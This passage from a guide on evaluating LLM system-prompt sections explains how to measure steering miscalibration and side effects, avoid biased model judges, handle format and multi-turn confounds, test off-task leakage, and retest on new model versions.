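A prompt can change the intended behaviour by the right amount and still change other things. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure the two problems separately. They asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If *z*₀ is the original text's position on these scales, *z*\* the requested position and *ẑ* the result, the total steering error is the distance

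error = ‖*z*\* − *ẑ*‖

The researchers split the error into a component along the requested direction and a component at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the first component divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the second component divided by the size of the actual change.

Suppose a user asks for difficulty to rise by 0.4 with no change in formality, and both rise by 0.3. The total error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The actual change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

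Real models did about as badly on side effects. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, had a median side-effect score of 0.718. When asked to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. Better prompts reduced Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but its side effects remained severe. Generating many versions and keeping the best one reduced the total error slowly and took a lot of compute.

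The referee section is meant to help the model detect real flaws. Its side effects include rejecting sound claims, harsh wording, extra length and broken format rules. The developer needs to score both detection and side effects, because a section that does nothing would look perfect if only side effects were scored. Chang and colleagues saw a version of this problem in a simpler test, where Llama 3.1 8B copied the original text unchanged for 13.2% of requests.

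### Judges that reward the wrong thing

A program can check a word limit, but the developer usually needs a person or another model to decide whether a review has found a planted error. It is better to ask this judge "Does the review identify the error described in this answer key?" than "How rigorous is this review?" A model judge may rate a review as more rigorous because it is longer or sterner, and the behavioural section can easily change both length and tone. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), a system prompt with a persona and explicit directives made replies 83.8 tokens longer on average and added 2.24 headings. The developer should also hide from the judge which prompt produced the review.

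Adjusting the scores for length is not always right either. Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that a persona has its effect partly through length, so the developer should report both the adjusted and unadjusted results.

A judge from the same model family as the reviewer may favour familiar style or share its blind spots. The developer should use judges from at least two other families and have people check a sample. Simple agreement can be misleading when most reviews pass. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but since each passes 90 items, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is therefore

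(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

which is only moderate agreement.

### Conversations and formats that spoil the comparison

Pairing works only while both conditions receive the same input. In a conversation, the user responds to the first review, so the two conversations may be about different objections by the second turn. The main comparison should therefore use the first reply. To test whether the model withdraws valid objections under pressure, the developer can start both conditions from the same written transcript that ends with an objection and the author's challenge to it. For free conversations, the developer can run several per document in each condition and compare the averages.

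Format can also change a score without changing the quality of the work. Jadhav and colleagues found that line breaks inside JSON replies caused almost every program to fail until they corrected how their software read the replies. Scoring software should record unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.

An unusually low baseline is another warning sign. In the same study, o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt but at least 77% with any added constraint. The researchers suggest that the model's hidden reasoning benefits from structure. A similar pattern could appear if the test failed to extract code from some of the plain replies, so a developer who sees such a jump should read some of the failed replies before concluding that the prompt helped.

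### Testing tasks outside the scope

To test whether the referee section affects other work, the developer needs perhaps 100 requests that don't ask for a review, including translations, summaries, edits and ordinary questions, because the 200 reviews cannot show this. Many should use the same research reports, since the section is most likely to affect other tasks when the material resembles what the model reviews. Some should come after a completed review, when the context contains both the instructions and the model's own criticisms. The developer should score whether the model raises objections that the user didn't request and whether it does the task as well as it does without the section.

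*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a similar design, with 20 texts that concern a persona's stated attribute and 20 that do not. It also compares prompts with and without an instruction that limits the attribute's scope. In the referee test, a good scope statement should reduce leakage on the off-task set without lowering the detection rate on reviews.

Finding no leakage in 100 requests does not rule it out. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A product that handles thousands of translations a day would need a larger test set.

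### Repeating the test on a new model

The result applies to the model version the developer tested. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini responded quite differently to the same combinations of constraints, and persona effects transfer poorly between models. The developer should record the exact version, prompts and settings. Alternating the two conditions is safer than running them on different days, because the provider may change the model without notice and the change could look like an effect of the section.

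When a new model arrives, the developer should run it with and without the old section to see whether the section still helps. Comparing the old and new models with the section in place would show only which model reviews better. If the new model finds the planted errors without the section, the section may now add only side effects.
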